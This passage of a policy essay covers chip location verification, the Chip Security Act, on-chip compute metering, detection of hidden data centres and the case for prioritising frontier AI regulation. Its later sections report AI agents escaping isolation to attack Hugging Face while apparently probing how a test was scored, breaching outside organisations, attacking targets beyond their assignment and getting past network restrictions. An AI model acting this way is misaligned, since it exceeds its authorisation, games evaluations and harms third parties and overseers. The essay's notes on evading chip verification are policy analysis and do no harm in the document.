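Here d is the distance to the chip, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 km a second) and t is the round-trip time. Suppose a server in Singapore gets the chip's reply in 10 milliseconds. Light covers 3,000 km in that time, and the signal had to go both ways, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the realistic limit is about 1,000 km.

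The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. A slow network also delays replies, so it can make an innocent owner look suspicious. If a chip that had never left Singapore took 40 milliseconds to reply, the delay would show only that it was up to 6,000 km away, a range that includes most of China. The server's position also matters. Hanoi is so close to the Chinese border that a server there would need a reply within about one millisecond to rule out China.

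The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone copied the key, another device near the server could answer in the chip's place.

### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act* has become more flexible since Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the U.S. Senate in 2025. As introduced, the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Licensed exporters would also have had to report credible information that someone had moved a chip, diverted it to another user or tampered with it.

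The version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an amendment to the House defence bill in June 2026 allows a year. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) also accepts methods that involve no new technology, such as regular on-site audits. In some cases, an American company that controls the chips could certify that it still has them all. The department could therefore meet its deadline with audits and certifications if technical tracking proved too difficult.

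The amendment lets the department keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. It does not direct the department to require new hardware, a kill switch or geofencing (a feature that disables a chip outside an approved area), and it exempts chips inside the United States. The final defence bill could differ from this text.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act point to smuggling. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, sees China's AI as heavily dependent on American technology and illicit purchases. A House panel passed the bill 42 to 0 in March, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The bill could also benefit exporters, because the government may approve larger shipments to friendly countries if it can check where chips go.

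The Semiconductor Industry Association objects that the required mechanisms are "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Eastland notes that Nvidia and others in an industry group had made the same objection to chip tracking, but that by December, after Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia was promoting a "new piece of technology" that tracks chips.

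### Nvidia's own tracking

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is software that customers install on their servers. It collects data about the chips and sends it to Nvidia's cloud, but does not control the chips. For the two newest generations of chips, it can also confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia could estimate which country a chip was in from the time signals took to reach the company's servers.

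Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026. In early November, it reportedly began requiring the software for companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia cloud partners. On November 30, shortly before Huang testified in Congress, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery.

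Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted, though that total includes chips from other makers. The company hasn't said when the new requirement will take effect or what will happen to customers who refuse. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that smugglers could decline to install the software while it was optional. Smugglers who buy chips second-hand and never deal with Nvidia could presumably still decline.

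This would matter less if every exported chip had to respond to a regular check, since a missed response would be a reason to investigate. The June amendment lets the department require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is not in a prohibited place. Owners would get the time they need for repairs. If 1% of a million exported chips failed to respond in a month for innocent reasons, investigators would have 10,000 cases to look into.

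The industry's objection is therefore partly right. Nvidia has shown that it can locate the chips of customers who cooperate, but nobody has publicly shown that the method works against an owner who tries to cheat.

How much privacy customers lose depends on the design. A simple timing check reveals little beyond a rough location. Fleet Intelligence also collects data on how busy the chips are and how much power they use, which an overseas company may not want an American supplier to have. Nvidia has published the code for the part that customers install, so they can examine what it sends.

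### Mechanisms inside the chip

Attestation, in which a chip proves cryptographically that it is running approved firmware (its built-in control software), already exists. Fleet Intelligence uses it, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*. This can show that nobody has altered the firmware, but not whether the chip is training a frontier model or forecasting the weather. To enforce a limit on training, a chip would have to measure its own work. Ansari describes three ways to build such a meter:

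- Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data transfers. Adapting them would be cheapest, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could probably falsify them through the firmware.
- A manufacturer could scatter thousands of small locks across the chip. Each would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip would need a new licence when it ran out. Ten thousand locks of 40,000 transistors each would take up 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors.
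- A separate processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, could monitor every instruction and data transfer. It would be easier to protect than thousands of exposed locks, but anyone who defeated it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

Even an accurate meter would not show whether a chip had helped train a large model. Running at 40% of capacity, an H100 would take about 289 days to use up an allowance of 10²² operations. If 10,000 chips each used up that allowance, they could have trained one model with 10²⁶ operations or done 10,000 unrelated jobs. A regulator would also need to know which chips had worked together, or to limit how fast they could exchange data.

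In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement. "Near-term" here means the remaining work is engineering rather than basic research.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Deployable now | Miss chips that developers own, and work at other providers |
| Software that recognises AI training | Deployable now with cooperative customers; near-term against evasion | Little testing against disguised work |
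| Customer identity checks | Near-term | Customers can spread work between providers |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| On-chip metering | Requires research and development | No working prototype |

Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A programme started now would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

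An inspector could also check a training run afterwards. The developer would keep its training data and intermediate copies of the model, and the inspector would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to see if the results matched the saved copies. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 H100s about three days. This could expose a developer that had falsely described a declared run, but it would not detect undeclared runs.

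A chip that reports only a yes or no would protect privacy better than an inspector would, but one that stops working without a new licence gives the licensor a lot of power over the owner. Congress has moved away from these ideas. Cotton's bill directed the Commerce Department to study ways of verifying workloads and altering illegally obtained chips, but Huizenga's version leaves out both.

### Proposed limits on training

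The more ambitious monitoring would support international agreements to limit AI development. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set limits on computing power. Scher and colleagues, who want to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, set the lowest limits. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global "pause button". *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, set higher limits and would require a licence for training well below those limits.

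| Proposal | Training prohibited above | Training under oversight above | Limits on clusters | Listed ways to find hidden sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | Monitoring above 16 H100s | Satellites, aircraft, power records, informants |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s; ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Satellites, aircraft, power records |
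| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s; ban above 10²⁰ FLOP/s | None |

The limits proposed by Scher and Al Ramiah would prohibit training another model with as much compute as GPT-4. Under the other two proposals, a licensed developer could use up to 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the American reporting threshold. In *A Narrow Path*, however, the cluster limit is stricter than the training limit, because the largest cluster allowed, at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s or about 10,000 H100s, would need eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% of capacity.

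The limit of 16 H100s, about $500,000 worth of chips, is low. At 40% of capacity, they perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about 18 days but would take about five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model from scratch on a single group of 16 is therefore no great danger. The low limit makes more sense as protection against someone combining many small groups, or against further training of an existing model. Scher and colleagues would prohibit such further training above 10²³ FLOP, which 16 H100s could reach in six months.

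### Finding undeclared data centres

An agreement has to keep known chips within the rules, bring new chips under monitoring and find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as limits fall. Inspectors know which buildings hold the known chips and could cut off the power there as a last resort, and only a few factories can make new chips. Undeclared chips are harder to find because the smaller a data centre is, the more it looks like any other building.

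Here is how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the proposed bans, again at 40% of capacity.

| H100s | What is visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 9.5 months | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days | 9.5 months | 79 years |
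| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment, unusual for the building's size | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | A very large industrial site | 7 hours | 3 days | 9.5 months |

Satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100 chips. This estimate comes from one open-source study, whose software found every site in its sample above that size but missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better.

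Some of the bans would be much easier to enforce than others. Breaking a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would take almost 80,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide. The chips needed to break a ban at 10²⁴ could fit in one shipping container. Al Ramiah and colleagues' ban at 10²⁵ falls in between, since 1,000 H100s could break it in less than ten months. Their proposal lists no way of finding undeclared sites.

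Electricity records are of limited help in finding hidden data centres. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, but millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power. Visiting the known data centres would be manageable. Sending two inspectors to each of 30,000 sites for two days a year would take 600 inspectors, each working 200 days. It would be harder to find a data centre that its owner had described as something else, such as a cold store.

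Combining detection methods makes a hidden site more likely to be found. If satellites, power records and informants each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a site, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. In practice they wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that hid a site from satellites would probably alter its electricity records too. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to conceal.

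### Arguments for and against an agreement

A government that thinks frontier training is dangerous may refuse to stop alone, for fear that a rival will carry on. Reliable checks would let both stop together. They could also support a milder agreement, such as a shared rule that developers must test models above a certain size, since each country would otherwise worry that the other was skipping the tests.

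Ansari adds that time to prepare is limited, because chipmaking may become less concentrated within about the time it would take to develop and spread on-chip mechanisms. This is a good reason to fund the research now, even for people who haven't decided whether they want an agreement.

Ansari also argues that the chips need only reveal tampering, not make it impossible. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies a similar standard to nuclear sites. This standard works if inspectors notice the tampering in time. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could complete a forbidden training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 29 days, so annual visits would be too infrequent, and inspectors would need to stay on site or leave sealed cameras and sensors there. Inspectors can shut down a data centre after a violation, but by then somebody may have copied the finished model.

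Distrust between the United States and China is a serious obstacle to verifying an agreement. The Chip Security Act would track American chip exports and exempt American data centres, but an agreement with China would have to cover both countries. China is unlikely to accept Nvidia's software as proof of its compliance, and the United States is unlikely to accept Chinese declarations about Huawei chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two governments would check each other.

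The need for secrecy makes verification harder. An inspector who can see enough to recognise a training run may also see enough to steal a company's methods. Governments would want to exempt their military data centres, which would then be the best places to hide a forbidden run. The search for hidden sites could intrude on individuals too, since Scher and colleagues' proposal includes monitoring where AI researchers work.

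Countries that catch a violation must also decide how to respond. They could threaten to stop selling chips to a small state that relied on imports, but this threat would be weak against the United States or, if it became self-sufficient in chips, China.

Better algorithms would also weaken an agreement over time. It could start with a limit that satellites can help enforce, but as algorithms improved, controlling the same capability would require lowering the limit into a range where detection is much less reliable. The agreement might still be worth having for the first few years.

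### Talks between the United States and China

The US and China are far from negotiating any of this. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Presidents Trump and Xi then agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to the White House's account in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents.

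Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). None of these aims involves limiting training. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation but no major breakthrough.

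Bessent said after the talks that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It would also be very hard to verify, because counting chips can't show whether an officer thought about a machine's recommendation before approving it.

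In Shenzhen, Trump also said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. That seems hard to reconcile with allowing international inspectors into American data centres. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, but that doesn't commit China to admitting inspectors either.

Former US officials make a more modest case for the talks, telling Chow that discussing safety gives Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China presumably learns about the United States too, but an incident channel could benefit both by stopping either government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. Such a channel would require much less trust than inspections. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until January 10, according to The Straits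 Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

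## The argument for giving these two areas priority

Many people who worry about an AI catastrophe think frontier AI regulation and compute governance deserve more effort than anything else in AI policy, even though Congress has not yet passed a frontier bill and the United States and China are far from admitting each other's inspectors. Many of them compare problems using a method from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and time do the most good.

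### How the method compares problems

The method asks how much harm a problem does, how much of it extra effort could solve, and how few people are already working on it. Its users call these importance (or scale), tractability and neglectedness. As a formula:

V = S × T / N

V is the good that one more person does, S is the value of solving the whole problem, and N is the number of people already working on it. T is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in the workforce, so if T is 0.1, a 10% increase solves 1% of the problem. One more person adds 0.1% to a field of 1,000 people but only 0.0001% to a field of a million. If S and T are the same for both fields, that person does a thousand times as much good in the smaller one.

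80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, uses an informal version of this. The top problems on its list are AI systems that gain power against human interests, people who use AI to seize power, and catastrophic pandemics. The nonprofit also says that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing the risks from AI.

Advocates rank these two areas first mainly because of the scale of the potential harm. Benjamin Todd, in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, estimates that a 1% reduction in the chance of an event that kills everyone would save about 80 million lives, without counting future generations. That figure is right if the chance falls by one percentage point. If a law instead removed a hundredth of a 5% risk, the chance would fall by only 0.05 percentage points, which would save 4 million lives in expectation. This is still an enormous benefit for one law,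 so the argument depends mainly on whether the risk is real and whether the law reduces it at all.

80,000 Hours says it is "pretty sure" that its ranking is wrong in some ways. The ranking relies on the view that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, may arrive soon and transform the world. Someone who rejected that view, and gave no special weight to future generations or extreme risks, would rank global health and factory farming higher. But 80,000 Hours thinks that if AGI could arrive as soon as 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly come first even for someone who cared only about people alive today.

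These arguments rank problems, but a legislature has to choose between laws. Someone could think AI is the world's most pressing problem and still doubt that chip controls would help.

### Who puts these areas first

In 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published twelve ideas for US policy that he tentatively thought would reduce existential risk from AI. Eight of them fall under frontier AI regulation or compute governance.

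| Idea | Area | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control exports of frontier models | Frontier AI regulation | No standing control; Commerce restricted two Anthropic models for 18 days in June |
| Require security features on advanced chips | Compute governance | No requirement |
| Track advanced chips and license large clusters | Compute governance | Tracking of exported chips awaits the defence bill; no licence for clusters |
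| License the development of frontier models | Frontier AI regulation | No licence |
| Require strong information security | Frontier AI regulation | The EU requires adequate protection; state laws require a plan |
| Require testing, partly by independent auditors | Frontier AI regulation | The EU requires testing; Illinois requires audits from 2028 |
| Require incident reports | Frontier AI regulation | In force in the EU and California |
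| Make it possible to shut down clusters and training runs quickly | Compute governance | No requirement |

The other four would fund research on making AI systems safe and understandable, fund research on defensive information security, let developers cooperate on safety without breaching antitrust law, and clarify when developers are liable for harm. Liability is a borderline case because it binds developers but also covers everyday injuries.

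Muehlhauser listed the ideas in no particular order and wrote that his post "shouldn't" convince anyone. He also thinks the United States generally regulates too much. The list is most useful for showing how the ideas depend on each other. He argues that a developer could escape the other compute rules by using undeclared chips if chips were not tracked, and that the government would struggle to enforce security requirements without a licence for frontier models. This is a reason to pursue the two areas together, but it also means that carrying out only half of the ideas could bring much less than half of the benefit.

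In August 2024, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance above technical safety research in its list of careers. According to its *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers*, governments had become more willing to act, industry was resisting regulation, and even a technical breakthrough would need rules to make every developer use it. Its *Technical governance* now counts compute governance, security standards for model weights and tests for dangerous capabilities among the most promising policy ideas. 80,000 Hours' agreement with Muehlhauser isn't independent confirmation, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

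The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more selective. Nick Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post that most of its staff tentatively support, recommends two priorities. The first is getting the US government to understand what is coming, for which Marsh wants a joint committee of Congress on AGI. The second is preparing for an agreement with China, for which he wants a chip registry and a tested way to convert data centres so that they can run approved models but not train new ones. He doesn't know whether export controls do more good than harm.

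AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 by jointly controlling the supply of new chips, locating existing ones and moving them into data centres that both sides audit. The two governments then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, says the plan explains how the countries would watch each other's chips but includes no procedure for making decisions. This is a serious gap because the limit rises only if both governments agree that raising it is safe.

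### Allies with different reasons

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, supports export controls, a chip registry and features that disable chips in unauthorised countries, according to its *Action Fund Policy Priorities*. It also wants safeguards against malicious use and protection for whistleblowers. When it endorsed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, it wrote about smuggled chips powering Chinese missile simulations and surveillance of Uyghurs, and didn't mention loss of control over AI. A group can hold both concerns, and arguments about China probably persuade more members of Congress.

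National security advocates, however, prioritize these areas mainly because of China. The AI OVERWATCH Act would treat chip exports much like arms sales. According to JD Supra, an earlier version would have banned sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for two years, after which the chips would no longer be at the technological frontier. This makes sense if the aim is to keep China a generation behind, but it does little to address fears about what American companies might build with the newest chips.

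Companies have other reasons for giving these areas priority. According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules on June 2, 2026, the day after a White House executive order on AI and in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. A developer may sincerely fear an accident, but it also benefits from having a single set of national rules and a say in how Congress writes them.

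These groups can pass a bill together and then disagree about how to use the law. A chip registry, for example, could help verify an agreement with China or enforce a blockade against it. Votes for chip bills are therefore poor evidence that Congress accepts the argument about catastrophe.

### The argument itself

Few advocates write out the whole argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. Frontier models could cause harm too great to repair.
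2. This harm would arise first in a few expensive projects.
3. Governments have to act before release to prevent some of it.
4. Companies won't take enough precautions on their own.
5. Compute gives regulators a view of these projects, and leverage over them, that other inputs don't.

The first four premises support frontier AI regulation, and the fifth adds compute governance. Someone who thought each was 80% likely, independently of the others, would give only a 33% chance that all five are true (0.8⁵). That may still be enough to justify giving these areas priority, because the harm in the first premise is so large. But that person would also give a 67% chance that at least one premise is false, and in that case the rules may do damage.

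### Could frontier models do irreparable harm?

AI agents have now repeatedly acted outside their authorisation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, investigated OpenAI's July incident and reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were apparently trying to find out how a test was scored. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and that malicious software from one of them had run on 15 systems.

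The incidents are good evidence that capable agents can do damage nobody asked for, and that leading developers can fail to contain them. They aren't evidence of irreparable harm, because Hugging Face is still operating and the companies found and stopped the agents.

Official tests suggest the problem grew with the next model. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reports. Customers get a version with safeguards, so these figures don't predict how often this would happen in ordinary use. They are more relevant to a stolen copy or a model that its developer uses internally.

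The evidence on biology is weaker. Todd writes that tests show the latest models would already help a non-specialist who wanted to build a biological weapon. Most such tests measure how well a model answers questions, but laboratory work also takes practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices were given a set of laboratory tasks. Half could use AI models, while the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

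Those percentages represent four of 77 people and five of 76. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so the result is consistent with AI nearly doubling the completion rate. The AI group also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. Still, the result counts against the prediction that AI would turn novices into competent virologists. The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody seems to have published a similar trial with this year's models. It also didn't measure how much AI helps a trained biologist, who may be the more dangerous user.

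The remaining evidence is expert opinion. Todd cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate for an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was about 5%, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 25%. Nobody can check these numbers against past cases, and people who build AI may overestimate its importance. But 5% is a high chance of an outcome that bad, and it would be strange to demand a disaster as proof. The premise is plausible enough to justify testing, reporting and security requirements, but stopping development for years would require better evidence.

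### Would the danger start in a few expensive projects?

If only a few companies can build the most capable models, a regulator can concentrate on those companies. How long this remains possible depends on how quickly other developers catch up. Models with public weights are the best way to measure how quickly they are catching up, because anyone can run these models.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. There was still a gap this September, when Xiaomi said that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of other open-weight models, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Index points don't convert neatly into months. Developers may also tune their models for well-known tests, so the lag in dangerous skills could be longer than the lag in scores.

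Suppose frontier models are three months ahead of equivalents that the public can download. Defenders who prepare in advance could use that time well, as a software company would if it fixed flaws that a new frontier model had found. But an Illinois auditor who visits once a year might examine a model after its equivalent was already public, and a legislature that waits to see what the new model can do would have far too little time to act.

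Muehlhauser also worried that customers would distil frontier models into smaller ones, so he would restrict some online access to frontier models as well as exports of their weights. This would lengthen the lag but somewhat hinder honest customers who need a lot of answers.

The best open-weight models also come from a few well-funded companies, so the case for concentrating on a few developers mostly holds. The case for concentrating on a few American developers is weaker, because several of these companies are Chinese. An American rule could cover every expensive American project and still miss one that publishes its weights in Shenzhen.

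### Why act before release?

Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons in 2023 for regulating the development of frontier models as well as their use.

Unexpected capabilities are the most basic problem. A developer can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its tests may miss some capabilities. Users discover more after release by writing better instructions, connecting the model to other software or training it further. A model that passes every test in March may therefore be able to do something alarming by June, even if nobody has changed its original weights.

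A developer may also know that a model has a dangerous ability and still fail to control it, which the paper calls the deployment safety problem. Users find ways round a model's refusals, and the model may behave badly in situations its training didn't include. Blocking every dangerous request would also block many harmless ones from chemists, doctors and security researchers.

A model's abilities can also proliferate. Other people can steal its weights, download them if the developer publishes them, or build a similar model themselves. The developer's safeguards then cannot stop those people from misusing the abilities.

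The three problems make each other worse. If nobody could copy a model, its developer could respond to an unexpected ability by withdrawing it, as Anthropic did when it disabled two models overnight in June. Proliferation would matter less if tests found every dangerous ability, because the developer would know what not to publish. Acting before release therefore matters most for open-weight models.

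This year's incidents add a reason that got less attention in 2023. Several of the agents that attacked other organisations were still in testing, so a rule that applies only once a model goes on sale would not yet have covered them.

People who defend open release argue that a dangerous use counts against publishing a model only if publication makes that use easier. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this case in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed assessing how much risk an open model adds to what people can already do with search engines and closed models, given existing defences. Most of the research they reviewed on misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, hadn't made this comparison. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency reached a similar conclusion and recommended monitoring open models without restricting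 them for now.

Open models also bring large benefits. Researchers can examine them without asking the developer's permission, hospitals can run them without sending patient records to another company, and start-ups can build on them without fearing that a supplier will raise its prices. Open models make it harder for a few companies or governments to control AI, which should appeal to anyone who shares 80,000 Hours' concern about seizures of power.

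This defence was stronger in 2024, when the models were less capable. The comparison it relies on now has different results in different fields. The biology trial suggests that giving novices a mid-2025 model adds little risk, but a model that breaks into networks on its own gives attackers a capability that a search engine doesn't. Developers can't recall published weights, so it seems reasonable to require serious testing before they publish a frontier model. This doesn't justify banning open weights in general, since most open-weight models are far from the frontier.

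### Will companies do enough on their own?

In their safety policies, the leading developers generally promise stronger precautions as a model reaches higher levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has "High" and "Critical" levels. In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities and restricted those capabilities to a small group of testers.

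These policies can change what a company does, but the company writes the policy, judges its own models and can amend the text. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, until a new version dropped it in February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

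Anthropic's decision isn't necessarily hypocritical, because companies face the same problem as governments that won't stop training alone. A developer that pauses by itself loses customers and staff, and a rival releases its model anyway. A rule that bound all developers would solve this. The decision is good evidence for the premise because Anthropic says it takes the danger seriously.

On the other hand, companies did pause some work this summer without a law requiring it. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got past network restrictions, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the October release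 of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*.

These decisions must have been expensive, and they show that AI companies will sometimes slow down for safety. But both companies paused only after incidents had occurred, and they decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. They were also facing investigations and a lot of bad publicity. We don't know whether they would have stopped if a rival had been about to overtake them, or if the victims had been less prominent.

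Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the speed of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This shows that companies can agree on some precautions quickly. But the other two steps require competitors and governments to take part, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Companies that agree to slow down together may also breach antitrust law, which is why Muehlhauser wanted an exemption for work on safety.

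The White House accord that six chief executives signed that month is becoming more specific. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the SI Force, the White House office in charge of the accord, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. If most of them meet the deadline, the voluntary approach will have produced audits a year before Illinois does. Supporters of regulation would still want to know what happens when an auditor objects. They also worry, the Associated Press reports, that AI systems are doing more of the work themselves and that the systems' reasoning is becoming less transparent, which makes a company's assurances harder to check.

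Companies have done more voluntarily than critics expected, mostly when they benefited from being seen to act. The premise that voluntary action is not enough holds best where precautions would make a company lose its lead.

### Does compute add what other inputs can't?

Chips are easier to find, count and withhold than data or algorithms. Whether this helps enough to make compute a high priority depends heavily on the specific compute policy.

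Marsh supports compute governance but has doubts about export controls. The controls keep chips from China, which would help if AGI arrived soon and the United States used its lead to work on safety. They also encourage smuggling and Chinese chipmaking, so a later agreement would have to deal with more hidden chips and a supply chain that Washington can't influence. The controls could help or hurt negotiations. Falling behind may persuade a reluctant China to make a deal, but if both governments are nearly willing, a stronger American position may convince Washington that it can win without one.

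He would rather restrict chipmaking machines, or allow exports of chips with built-in verification. His registry would begin with what intelligence agencies can find and what the government can require American owners to disclose. The data-centre conversion would need public research money, trials at small sites and a few thousand trained installers and auditors. He prefers conversion to unplugging the chips because unplugging them would end AI companies' income from existing models, and the companies would lobby much harder against that.

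*AI 2040* estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. If 1.5% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count stayed hidden, that would be about 300,000 chips. A government that secretly held a tenth of those, each as fast as an H100, could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three months. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to give their owner a decisive advantage. That could be right, but the estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve in secret, which can't be learned from chip counts.

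This premise supports registries, reporting of large computing clusters and research on verification more strongly than it supports denying chips to China. The first three measures have the least momentum in Congress.

### Are these areas still neglected?

When Muehlhauser wrote his list, hardly anyone in Congress was working on these ideas. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to restrict remote access to controlled chips. Crowell & Moring cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress in November. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate.

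Three frontier bills are now under discussion: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act from a bipartisan group in the House. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and the MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release, according to Hashim and colleagues. None would displace stricter state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, is winning on that point, since it opposes pre-emption until strong federal protections exist, according to its *Our Priorities*. States also continue to act. Connecticut, for example, has adopted a narrower law on internal risk reports and whistleblowers, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

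An issue that dominates a national election isn't neglected in the usual sense of the word. 80,000 Hours accepts in principle that it would have to lower the rank of any problem that became common sense. Under the formula, if ten times as many people work on frontier rules and nothing else changes, each newcomer does a tenth as much good.

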